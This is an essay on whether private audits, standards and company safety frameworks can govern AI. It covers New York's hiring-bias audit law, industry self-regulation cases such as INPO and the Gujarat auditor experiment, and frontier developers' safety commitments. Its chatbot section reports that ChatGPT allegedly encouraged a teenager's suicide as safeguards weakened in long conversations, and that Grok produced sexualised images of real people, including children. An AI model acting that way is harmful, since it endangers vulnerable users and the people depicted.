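A longer search found more audits, but still for few large companies. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report, more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of the audits. Some employers or auditors also replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Job applicants can't reasonably be expected to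 do a search like this before deciding where to apply.

Employers can also have a financial reason not to publish a bad audit result, or not to commission an audit at all. An employer that breaks the law risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit showing a low ratio could help the plaintiffs. The law offers employers no protection from liability in return for publishing.

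Companies seem to want audits for their own purposes. By January 2024, Fichter's firm alone had completed them for a few dozen vendors. Yet *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Vendors may find an audit useful when they sell to employers, even if applicants never see it.

Some employers responded by avoiding AI hiring tools altogether, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes. It is hard to say whether that helped applicants, because human recruiters discriminate too and no law requires employers to publish audits of them.

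### What the audits measured

The published results look reassuring, but they are weak evidence about the tools whose audits nobody can find. The 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. If employers with low ratios keep them private, the published ratios will be high however biased the tools are.

Missing data can also hide a problem. If a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But suppose another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and 50 of them advanced. If all 200 were women, the tool advanced 470 of 1,200 women, and the ratio falls to 0.78, which fails the rule. This is the extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that tools could often fail the rule once they allowed for missing data. They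 also criticise audits that use "test data" instead of an employer's real applicants.

For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked for the auditing company Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio between the two shares is a perfect 1.0. But if men hold the top 20 scores and the hospital interviews only the 20 highest scorers, it will interview no women.

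The law also does not specify whether an audit should cover the program alone or the whole hiring decision (Cen and Alur 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define even "independent auditor", so auditors, vendors and employers had to decide what it meant in practice.

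Private auditors can do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out an audit for the same law that also examines how a company governs the tool and assesses its risks. But an employer that only wants to comply has no reason to pay for the extra work, and a careful auditor may lose business to one who does the minimum.

### How the city enforced the law

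New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of that enforcement. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DiNapoli called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

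According to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. These are the employers it most needs to find. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department also took in complaints inconsistently and did not review bias audits adequately. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

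Much of this was a failure of public regulation. The city wrote a narrow definition, set no minimum ratio and rarely looked for violations. It would be unfair to blame private auditors for audits that nobody commissioned. But there is little evidence here that private checks can deal with hiring bias without the law. Employers published few audits even when they faced a fine, and most would probably publish fewer without one.

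### Children and sexual deepfakes

Makers of consumer chatbots can change their own rules quickly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, after several families sued it.

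No legislature could have changed the products that fast. But in both cases the company acted after families had sued, so the threat of liability was part of the reason for the changes. Parents also cannot easily check whether an age filter works or whether the company has since relaxed it. California responded with SB 243, signed in October 2025, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured people sue. SB 1119 followed in 2026 with compulsory child-safety audits.

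Company safeguards work less well against sexual deepfakes. If one image generator blocks a request to undress a real woman in a photograph, the user can look for another that allows it. In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, and posted many of them on X. The company first limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers. It blocked such edits for everyone only after regulators in several countries began investigating.

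An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, has also developed a technical standard for recording where an image came from. This can help a newspaper reader spot a faked photograph of a politician. It does much less for someone shown in a fake nude, who may be humiliated even if every viewer knows the picture is false. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 addresses that harm directly by making it a crime to publish such images without consent and requiring platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

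### The case for private standards

Regulators have weaknesses too, so the examples so far don't settle whether regulation would work better. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) compares regulation and private standards as they work in practice and concludes that private standards are the better of two imperfect options. The private standards it discusses are voluntary technical and management standards that companies, academics and civil society groups agree on in bodies such as ISO.

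Supporters of private governance first argue that it can draw on more expertise than government agencies have. Private employers have offered new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year, which agencies cannot match. Agencies could not rely on a few generalists either, because testing a medical program requires different knowledge from testing a self-driving car. People who build and use these systems also see failures before officials do.

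Private bodies can also adapt faster than governments. European officials spent more than a year drafting the EU's AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a particular use, then had to revise it after ChatGPT arrived. Standards also compete, so companies can abandon a bad one. Wi-Fi became the standard for connecting devices to home networks because it was faster and had a longer range than Bluetooth, which many people had once expected to fill that role.

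Finally, standards can cross borders. New York City can regulate local employers but not vendors based elsewhere, even though those vendors hold the training data that an auditor may need. But a hospital in New York can use its contract to require a foreign vendor to follow an international standard.

The Wi-Fi comparison works less well for discrimination. People who chose a poor wireless standard got a slow connection themselves, but when an employer chooses a lax bias standard, the harm falls mostly on the applicants it rejects. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards against bias may not improve a company's profits, at least in the short term, and that companies may prefer standards bodies that let them write weak rules. Large companies can also afford full-time staff to work on standards, while charities often cannot afford to take part.

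They think other pressures will make up for this. Companies may adopt stricter standards to avoid new regulation or bad publicity. Discrimination law already applies to AI, and a company that followed a recognised standard could use that as evidence of reasonable care in some lawsuits. This is a reasonable answer when regulators and courts pose a real threat. But an agency that finds one potential violation where the comptroller found 17 is not a real threat, and neither are applicants who don't know that a program rejected them.

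The argument from speed also applies more to some rules than to others. Methods for testing a hiring program may need frequent changes, but the rule against rejecting people because of their race does not become outdated when a new model comes out. Mueller and Yoo's other main example of outdated regulation is the use of computing power to decide which models need extra oversight, an idea that DeepSeek's cheaper training methods called into question. Both examples concern rules for general-purpose AI, including the most capable models. If speed were the main consideration, it would favor private governance of frontier AI, which is the opposite of the proposed split.

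Private bodies can't always move quickly either. Mueller and Yoo warn that a standard written before anyone knows what works may give a false sense of safety. The international committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, but they mostly cover management, basic concepts and terminology. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, was published only in 2025, so there has been little time to learn whether certified companies cause less harm.

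### Testing AI where people use it

Private verification could be designed to deal with more of these problems. Kalkar and colleagues complain that policymakers have instead planned independent verification organisations mainly around frontier models and catastrophic risks. From 2028, an Illinois law will require yearly outside audits of how large frontier developers handle catastrophic risk, while Connecticut's pilot for checking AI systems in general is voluntary. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government act only on an imminent risk of an event that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1bn of damage, a threshold that a biased hiring program would never meet.

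A check of the underlying model could miss the bias. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an employer might use one model both to screen applicants and to draft emails, and that only the screening may need an independent evaluation. The result can also change when the vendor updates the program or another employer uses it differently. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to assess a particular version for a particular use, and to keep checking it once it is in use. The law would require developers to share technical information with the verifier, even when the verifier is assessing another company's product.

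Under their plan, the hospital and the vendor would pay into a compulsory fund, and an independent administrator would choose the verifier. If the vendor withheld data, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so withholding data would not result in a pass. The hospital and the vendor would each receive findings about their own part, and the public would get a statement of the overall result and its limits. These changes would fix some of the worst problems seen in New York.

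It would also need many new institutions. The fund administrator, the body that designates verifiers and the body that certifies their staff mostly do not exist yet. The paper's authors work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation and would benefit from a larger market for it. They do not propose evaluating everything, and accept that a developer's own tests or existing sector rules will sometimes be enough.

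Kalkar and colleagues treat a verifier's findings as evidence for regulators, courts and buyers, who decide how to act on it. If lawmakers set no limit on bias, even an excellent audit could be published without the hospital changing anything. The proposal makes private checks much better but still relies on public rules to give them consequences.

### Who decides what is fair?

A standards body can work out how to measure a hiring gap, but someone also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, which Mueller and Yoo recognise is a value judgement. The democratic objection to private governance is that non-discrimination is a right, so it should not depend on whether an employer volunteers to respect it. It also should not be defined by an organisation that applicants cannot vote out or otherwise hold to account.

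Even an open standards process can leave people out. In an example from Mueller and Yoo, civil society organisations make up 15% of the participants and most of them oppose a proposal. The other 85% could still declare a consensus if they had made a genuine effort to address the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each stakeholder group instead. That would give civil society a veto, but somebody would still have to decide which organisations speak for job applicants.

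Industry can influence public rules too, so passing a law does not guarantee that affected people will have much say in it. Groves and colleagues describe how industry lobbying shaped the definition of hiring tools in New York's law. Mueller and Yoo cite a study in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did.

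But people can challenge a bad law in ways they can't challenge a private standard. In New York, an elected official investigated the agency in charge, published its failures and got it to promise changes. An applicant who thinks a certifier has been too lenient can complain to the certifier or the body that accredits it, but has no vote over either. This is a good reason to let public authorities decide which employers the rules cover and how much unequal treatment they allow, even if private auditors do the checking.

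### Which present harms suit private rules?

Private governance is most promising when the organisation that buys an AI system also suffers from its faults. If a hospital's transcription software garbles doctors' notes, the doctors will notice. The hospital can demand a fix, withhold payment or buy another product, and common standards make products easier to compare. The same reasoning applies to unreliable business software and many security flaws. This judgement rests more on reasoning about buyers' incentives than on direct evidence, because researchers have studied certification much less than New York's bias audits.

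Private governance only partly handles the harm from chatbots that give unsafe advice. Companies can improve their safeguards within weeks, and users or their families can sometimes trace the harm to a chatbot and sue. But children and people in distress are poorly placed to judge a product themselves, so outside checks should be compulsory for services that many of them use.

Voluntary rules handle discrimination badly because its victims usually cannot see it and the company that could correct it may gain nothing from doing so. Private auditors can measure it, provided that the law specifies who must be audited and what happens after a bad result. Auditors can do less about sexual deepfakes, since the people who make them can choose the tool with the weakest safeguards. Victims need the power to get the images removed, and they need the police to pursue whoever published them.

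## What do other industries show about private safety rules?

Private bodies were checking dangerous products long before anyone audited hiring software. Five American cases are worth comparing because they differ in how much harm a failure could do and how much power the state had over the companies.

| Case | Who wrote the rules | Who paid for the checks | Private sanction | What the state could do |
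|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters Laboratories: electrical goods, from 1894 | The laboratory | Insurers at first, then manufacturers | Loss of the safety mark | Require tested products in building codes and workplaces |
| Responsible Care: chemical plants, from 1989 | The industry's trade association | Each company, which assessed itself | Expulsion, which the association had never used | Enforce pollution law separately |
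| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: reactors, from 1979 | The institute, which the utilities run | The utilities jointly | Bad ratings, dearer insurance and pressure from other utilities | Shut down the reactor |
| Credit rating agencies: mortgage securities, before 2008 | Each agency | The issuer of the security | A lower rating | Recognise agencies, but not dictate their methods |
| Boeing 737 MAX, certified in 2017 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing, which employed many of the checkers | Refusal to approve a design | Refuse certification or ground the aircraft |

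### Who pays for a wrong answer?

In the early 1890s, electrical faults were burning down buildings while manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. William Merrill, an electrical inspector who worked for insurers, opened a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test the products himself. In a Korea Times opinion piece, the founders of an AI assurance company describe his premise as "a manufacturer's assurance about its own product is not evidence". Insurers funded the work, and they had reason to want honest results because they paid for the fires. Fires were also common enough to show which products were dangerous.

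Manufacturers later took over the cost by paying testing fees, which gave Underwriters Laboratories (UL) a reason to please them. Several things limited the damage. UL tested against published standards and inspected factories without warning after approving a product. For much of the twentieth century it had few serious competitors, so a manufacturer whose product failed could not easily go elsewhere. Many local building codes came to require tested equipment, and a shop or builder might refuse a product without UL's mark.

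Companies could still cheat. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a large maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had used deceptive practices to obtain UL approval. Wiring codes and materials also improved over the same period, which makes it hard to say how many fires UL prevented. Still, UL's history supports private governance of frequent, visible harms, particularly when the people who pay for those harms also pay for the tests.

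Credit rating agencies started with a similar advantage and gave it up. Investors originally bought ratings by subscription, and they wanted to know which bonds were risky. In about 1970 the agencies began to charge bond issuers instead. An issuer wants a high rating, and it can take its business to whichever agency offers one. By the 2000s a few banks were creating a large share of the mortgage securities that needed ratings, so an agency that displeased one of them could lose a lot of work.

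The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Government rules had made matters worse by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. This increased demand for good ratings without requiring anyone to check whether the agencies were trustworthy. Standard & Poor's and Moody's did not settle the main federal lawsuits over these ratings until 2015 and 2017.

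There is more direct evidence that payment affected ratings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Another study found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing securities made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with clients.

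Besides being paid by the issuers they rated, the agencies relied on models that underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the whole country at once, so even an honest analyst using them could have been badly wrong. Issuers had also paid for ordinary corporate bond ratings since the 1970s without a comparable collapse. The agencies had long records of corporate defaults to learn from, but little experience of the new mortgage securities in a national downturn. For catastrophic AI risks, private auditors' lack of relevant experience is at least as worrying as the conflict of interest that their critics often cite.

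### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The High Court there had made private environmental audits compulsory for highly polluting plants in 1996. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

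The rules already included many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. Proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

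The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the plants in the new system, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
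- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year they paid auditors according to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but the back-checks showed that only 41% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks put only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors under the old system reported as legal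 was about 29 percentage points higher than the share in the back-checks.

Under the new system, that excess fell to about 5 in every 100, a drop of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they were assigned and paid centrally. Because the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

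About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but a plant slightly over the limit still had little to fear. New York's hiring law, by contrast, attaches no penalty to a bad audit result itself.

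The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured reduction, and the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. They also introduced the changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who did the back-checks might have started colluding with auditors.

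This is much stronger evidence than the five historical cases offer, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It supports proposals to pay AI auditors from a common fund and have someone other than the audited company assign them. Back-checks could work well for a hiring tool, because a second auditor can recalculate the selection rates from the same data. For a frontier model, a second laboratory could repeat a dangerous-capability test, but the two laboratories might agree on the result and still not know whether the model is safe to release, because they would lack the kind of legal limit that engineers in Gujarat could compare their readings with.

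### Responsible Care and its missing sanctions

The American chemical industry tried to improve its members' behaviour without an outside auditor. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded by requiring every member to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

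King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes codes that listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to work continually to reduce its waste, but could do so by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the industry association. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

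To see whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, worked, King and Lenox studied toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined were dirtier than comparable companies that did not, and in the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

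When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' progress than that it made them worse. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over these years, and non-members accounted for the faster improvement after 1990. The programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it.

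*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names three problems that can undermine self-regulation programmes. Heavy polluters may join to improve their image (adverse selection), members may stop trying once they have the label (moral hazard), and companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others (free riding). *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified similar weaknesses in Responsible Care.

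King and Lenox add that the members were protecting their reputation rather than a natural resource. Fishermen who overfish soon catch less, but a chemical company can gain from a better public image without polluting less, at least until somebody measures its emissions. Outsiders could measure emissions in this case only because federal law required companies to report them. The association later made compliance and auditing mandatory, a change that Basta, writing in the chemical trade press, called "remarkable". King and Lenox's data end before those reforms, so their findings apply only to the early programme.

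### Boeing's power to check itself

The 737 MAX had to meet safety rules written by the FAA, and no airline could fly it without the agency's approval. But the FAA lacked the staff and expertise to examine every part of a modern airliner, so it authorised some Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid their salaries, and their managers worked to Boeing's deadlines. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

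The aircraft had new software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing made it more powerful during development, but it still relied on a single sensor at a time. The FAA left much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and some FAA officials did not know about the change. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software's importance, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1m per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided what training to require.

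False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft after many other countries had done so. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and penalises managers who interfere with them.

Delegation cannot be the full explanation, since the FAA had delegated similar work for decades while flying became much safer. But the case shows a weakness in relying on a public backstop. A regulator may not use its power to stop a dangerous product, because most of what it knows comes from the company. The same could happen to an AI agency whose staff read verifiers' reports but could not test a model themselves.

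### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the main counterexample to the claim that private bodies cannot manage catastrophic risks. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and nuclear utilities founded INPO later that year. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and credits INPO with transforming safety in the industry.

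INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect each plant about every two years. The system covered 104 reactors belonging to 26 utilities when Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* described it. INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and keeps the ratings from the public. But chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and bad ratings can raise insurance costs, as industry leaders explained in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

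Rees's title refers to the utilities' shared fate. An accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them, so every utility had an interest in how the others ran their reactors. The Price-Anderson Act also linked them financially through shared accident charges. The blogger Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Membership is nominally voluntary, but a utility would struggle to operate without it.

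Competition was also weak. Most utilities at the time sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, and could often recover the cost of safety work from customers. A utility could teach a neighbour how to avoid an accident without losing business to that neighbour. King and Lenox cite weak competition as one reason INPO did better than Responsible Care, along with the small number of companies and the presence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

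The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrates what INPO could and could not do without the NRC. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric. The utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC. INPO found clear signs of decline in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant the worst possible rating, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". INPO inspectors returned in April 1986, and in October they raised the rating to 4.

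On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Later interviews included accounts of video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. By then INPO had warned the utility's leaders for more than two years, but the problem continued and INPO had no power to stop the reactor. The NRC had that power but had also been slow to use it. Its own 1986 assessment had criticised the plant's management, and its chairman had met the chief executive privately that November.

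INPO was more useful after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and submitted a recovery plan focused on the plant. Pate told the company's board that senior management was the real problem and that changes under the plan were unlikely to last. The NRC also rejected the company's explanation, and its chairman said the plant would not restart soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Austin resigned in February 1988 after INPO's criticism became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The private inspectors understood the management failure in detail, and the regulator's order meant the company could no longer ignore them.

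Not everyone credits INPO with making reactors safer. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes the industry's safety culture to protest movements and to the tougher regulation that followed the accident. The NRC was not always a strong backstop either. The watchdog group POGO complained in the 1990s that the agency had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel that both INPO and the NRC had missed. Acid had eaten away the lid there, leaving only a thin steel lining in place.

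The lack of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it looks. American reactors have accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation since 1979. As with AI developers, a clean record only sets an upper limit on the risk, here about 0.075% a year per reactor. With about 95 reactors, that still allows a 7% chance of a meltdown somewhere each year. Events that happen more often, such as unplanned shutdowns, provide better evidence, and these shutdowns fell sharply during the 1980s and 1990s. INPO could track small failures that engineers knew might lead to large ones, which partly solves the problem of learning about rare disasters.

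### Could the nuclear model work for AI?

The severity of the risk is a poor guide to which of these five private systems worked. INPO handled the most dangerous technology and has one of the better records, while Responsible Care did little about routine emissions. Boeing's case suggests that legal authority is not a reliable guide either. UL's early backers and the reactor owners both stood to lose money if somebody else's product or plant failed. Inspectors in both industries could also recognise bad work, and companies found it costly to operate without their approval. Five selected cases cannot prove that these features cause success, but the Gujarat experiment supports the importance of the checker's incentives and of a regulator who acts on the results.

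The oil industry is an early test of whether other industries can copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the commission's co-chair, William Reilly, thought such a body would need strong backing from a regulator. The commission doubted that the American Petroleum Institute could set reliable standards while serving as the industry's main lobbyist, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety within that organisation.

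Frontier AI has even fewer leading companies than the nuclear industry had utilities, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. But a new AI developer can enter the market without the kind of licence a utility needed to run a reactor, and a foreign company can release a powerful model that anyone may download. Even the existing industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, does not include xAI.

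The companies' fates are also less closely tied. A severe AI accident might lead governments to restrict every developer, so each has some reason to care about the others' safety. But a smaller accident might just send customers to a rival. No law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents the way the Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners pay. AI developers also compete to release better models within months of each other, so sharing a safety technique or waiting for an inspection can hurt them more than it hurt a utility with its own territory. Antitrust law may also limit how far they can punish a careless member, a problem that King and Lenox noted in the chemical industry.

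INPO's expertise is harder to copy. Its inspectors had run reactors and knew what a competent control room looked like. AI evaluators do not yet agree on what a safe frontier model looks like, and many of them depend on developers for access and for some of their income. The opinion piece in The Korea Times argues that people need a way to measure a technology before a profession can vouch for it. If that is right, an AI version of INPO founded now would bring useful people together but would not immediately give them a reliable test.

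A credible regulator is the feature governments could most directly supply. The NRC licenses every commercial reactor, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. The US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that it can also intervene against an AI model, but that was an emergency measure. No American agency routinely licenses frontier models or inspects the companies that build them.

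The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that private experts can do much of the work of preventing a catastrophe, which counts against leaving that work entirely to officials. It is much weaker evidence for a scheme that developers can decline to join, because a utility that refused INPO's inspections would have had trouble insuring its reactors and would still have had to satisfy the NRC. An American AI developer that refused similar inspections could keep training and selling its models.

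## Have frontier AI companies kept their own safety rules?

American AI developers can still refuse most inspectors, but the leading ones have written their own safety rules. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of companies promised governments that they would publish these rules, usually called safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that twelve have since done so and six have not.

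### How a framework works

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would need extra precautions. The threshold might be helping a person with ordinary scientific training through steps where beginners usually fail. The developer then tests the model, perhaps by comparing how far volunteers get with and without it on a similar but harmless task. If the model crosses the threshold, the framework requires certain safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. The company can release the model if the safeguards work, and otherwise should hold it back or stop training it.

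Stelling and colleagues, who work for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, want companies to quantify both the danger and the safeguard. For example, if volunteers using the model complete 60% of the task, the filters might have to stop 99% of dangerous requests. If people made 10,000 such requests a year, 100 would still get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much risk the company is willing to take, which it should state beforehand as a probability and severity of harm. Otherwise it can lower its standards without outsiders noticing.

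Because each company judges its own compliance, a safety framework restrains the company only if the wording is precise enough for outsiders to recognize a violation.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Researchers have had the most time to check an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House persuaded 15 companies to make in 2023. Apple joined them in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to search their models for dangers, report the models' limitations and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

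In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two people independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

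OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten companies averaged 41%, with Apple last at 13%. The average for all 16 was 53%.

The companies did best at keeping promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Eight scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, although rewards for finding flaws work only if people know about them.

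The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. A zero does not prove that a company's security was poor, because good security can require secrecy. But at least one company met each of the three indicators for this commitment, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

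The scores could be too generous as well as too harsh. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The White House didn't set up a way to monitor the companies or make them publish what they did, so nobody can say how they would have behaved without the commitments.

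### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues assessed the newer frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores are for written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework could score lower than a careless company with a detailed one. Stelling and colleagues also deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 of Abu Dhabi write its framework, which came third. That involvement is a reason not to make much of small differences in rank.

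The specific gaps are more informative than the total scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. None committed to a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed, and seven of the 12 did not provide for internal audits. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. Wording this vague makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

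Elon Musk's xAI fell short of a fairly clear promise to share its test results. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. Grok 4 also exceeded specific thresholds for hacking ability that xAI had set in a draft of its framework. The final framework, released in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

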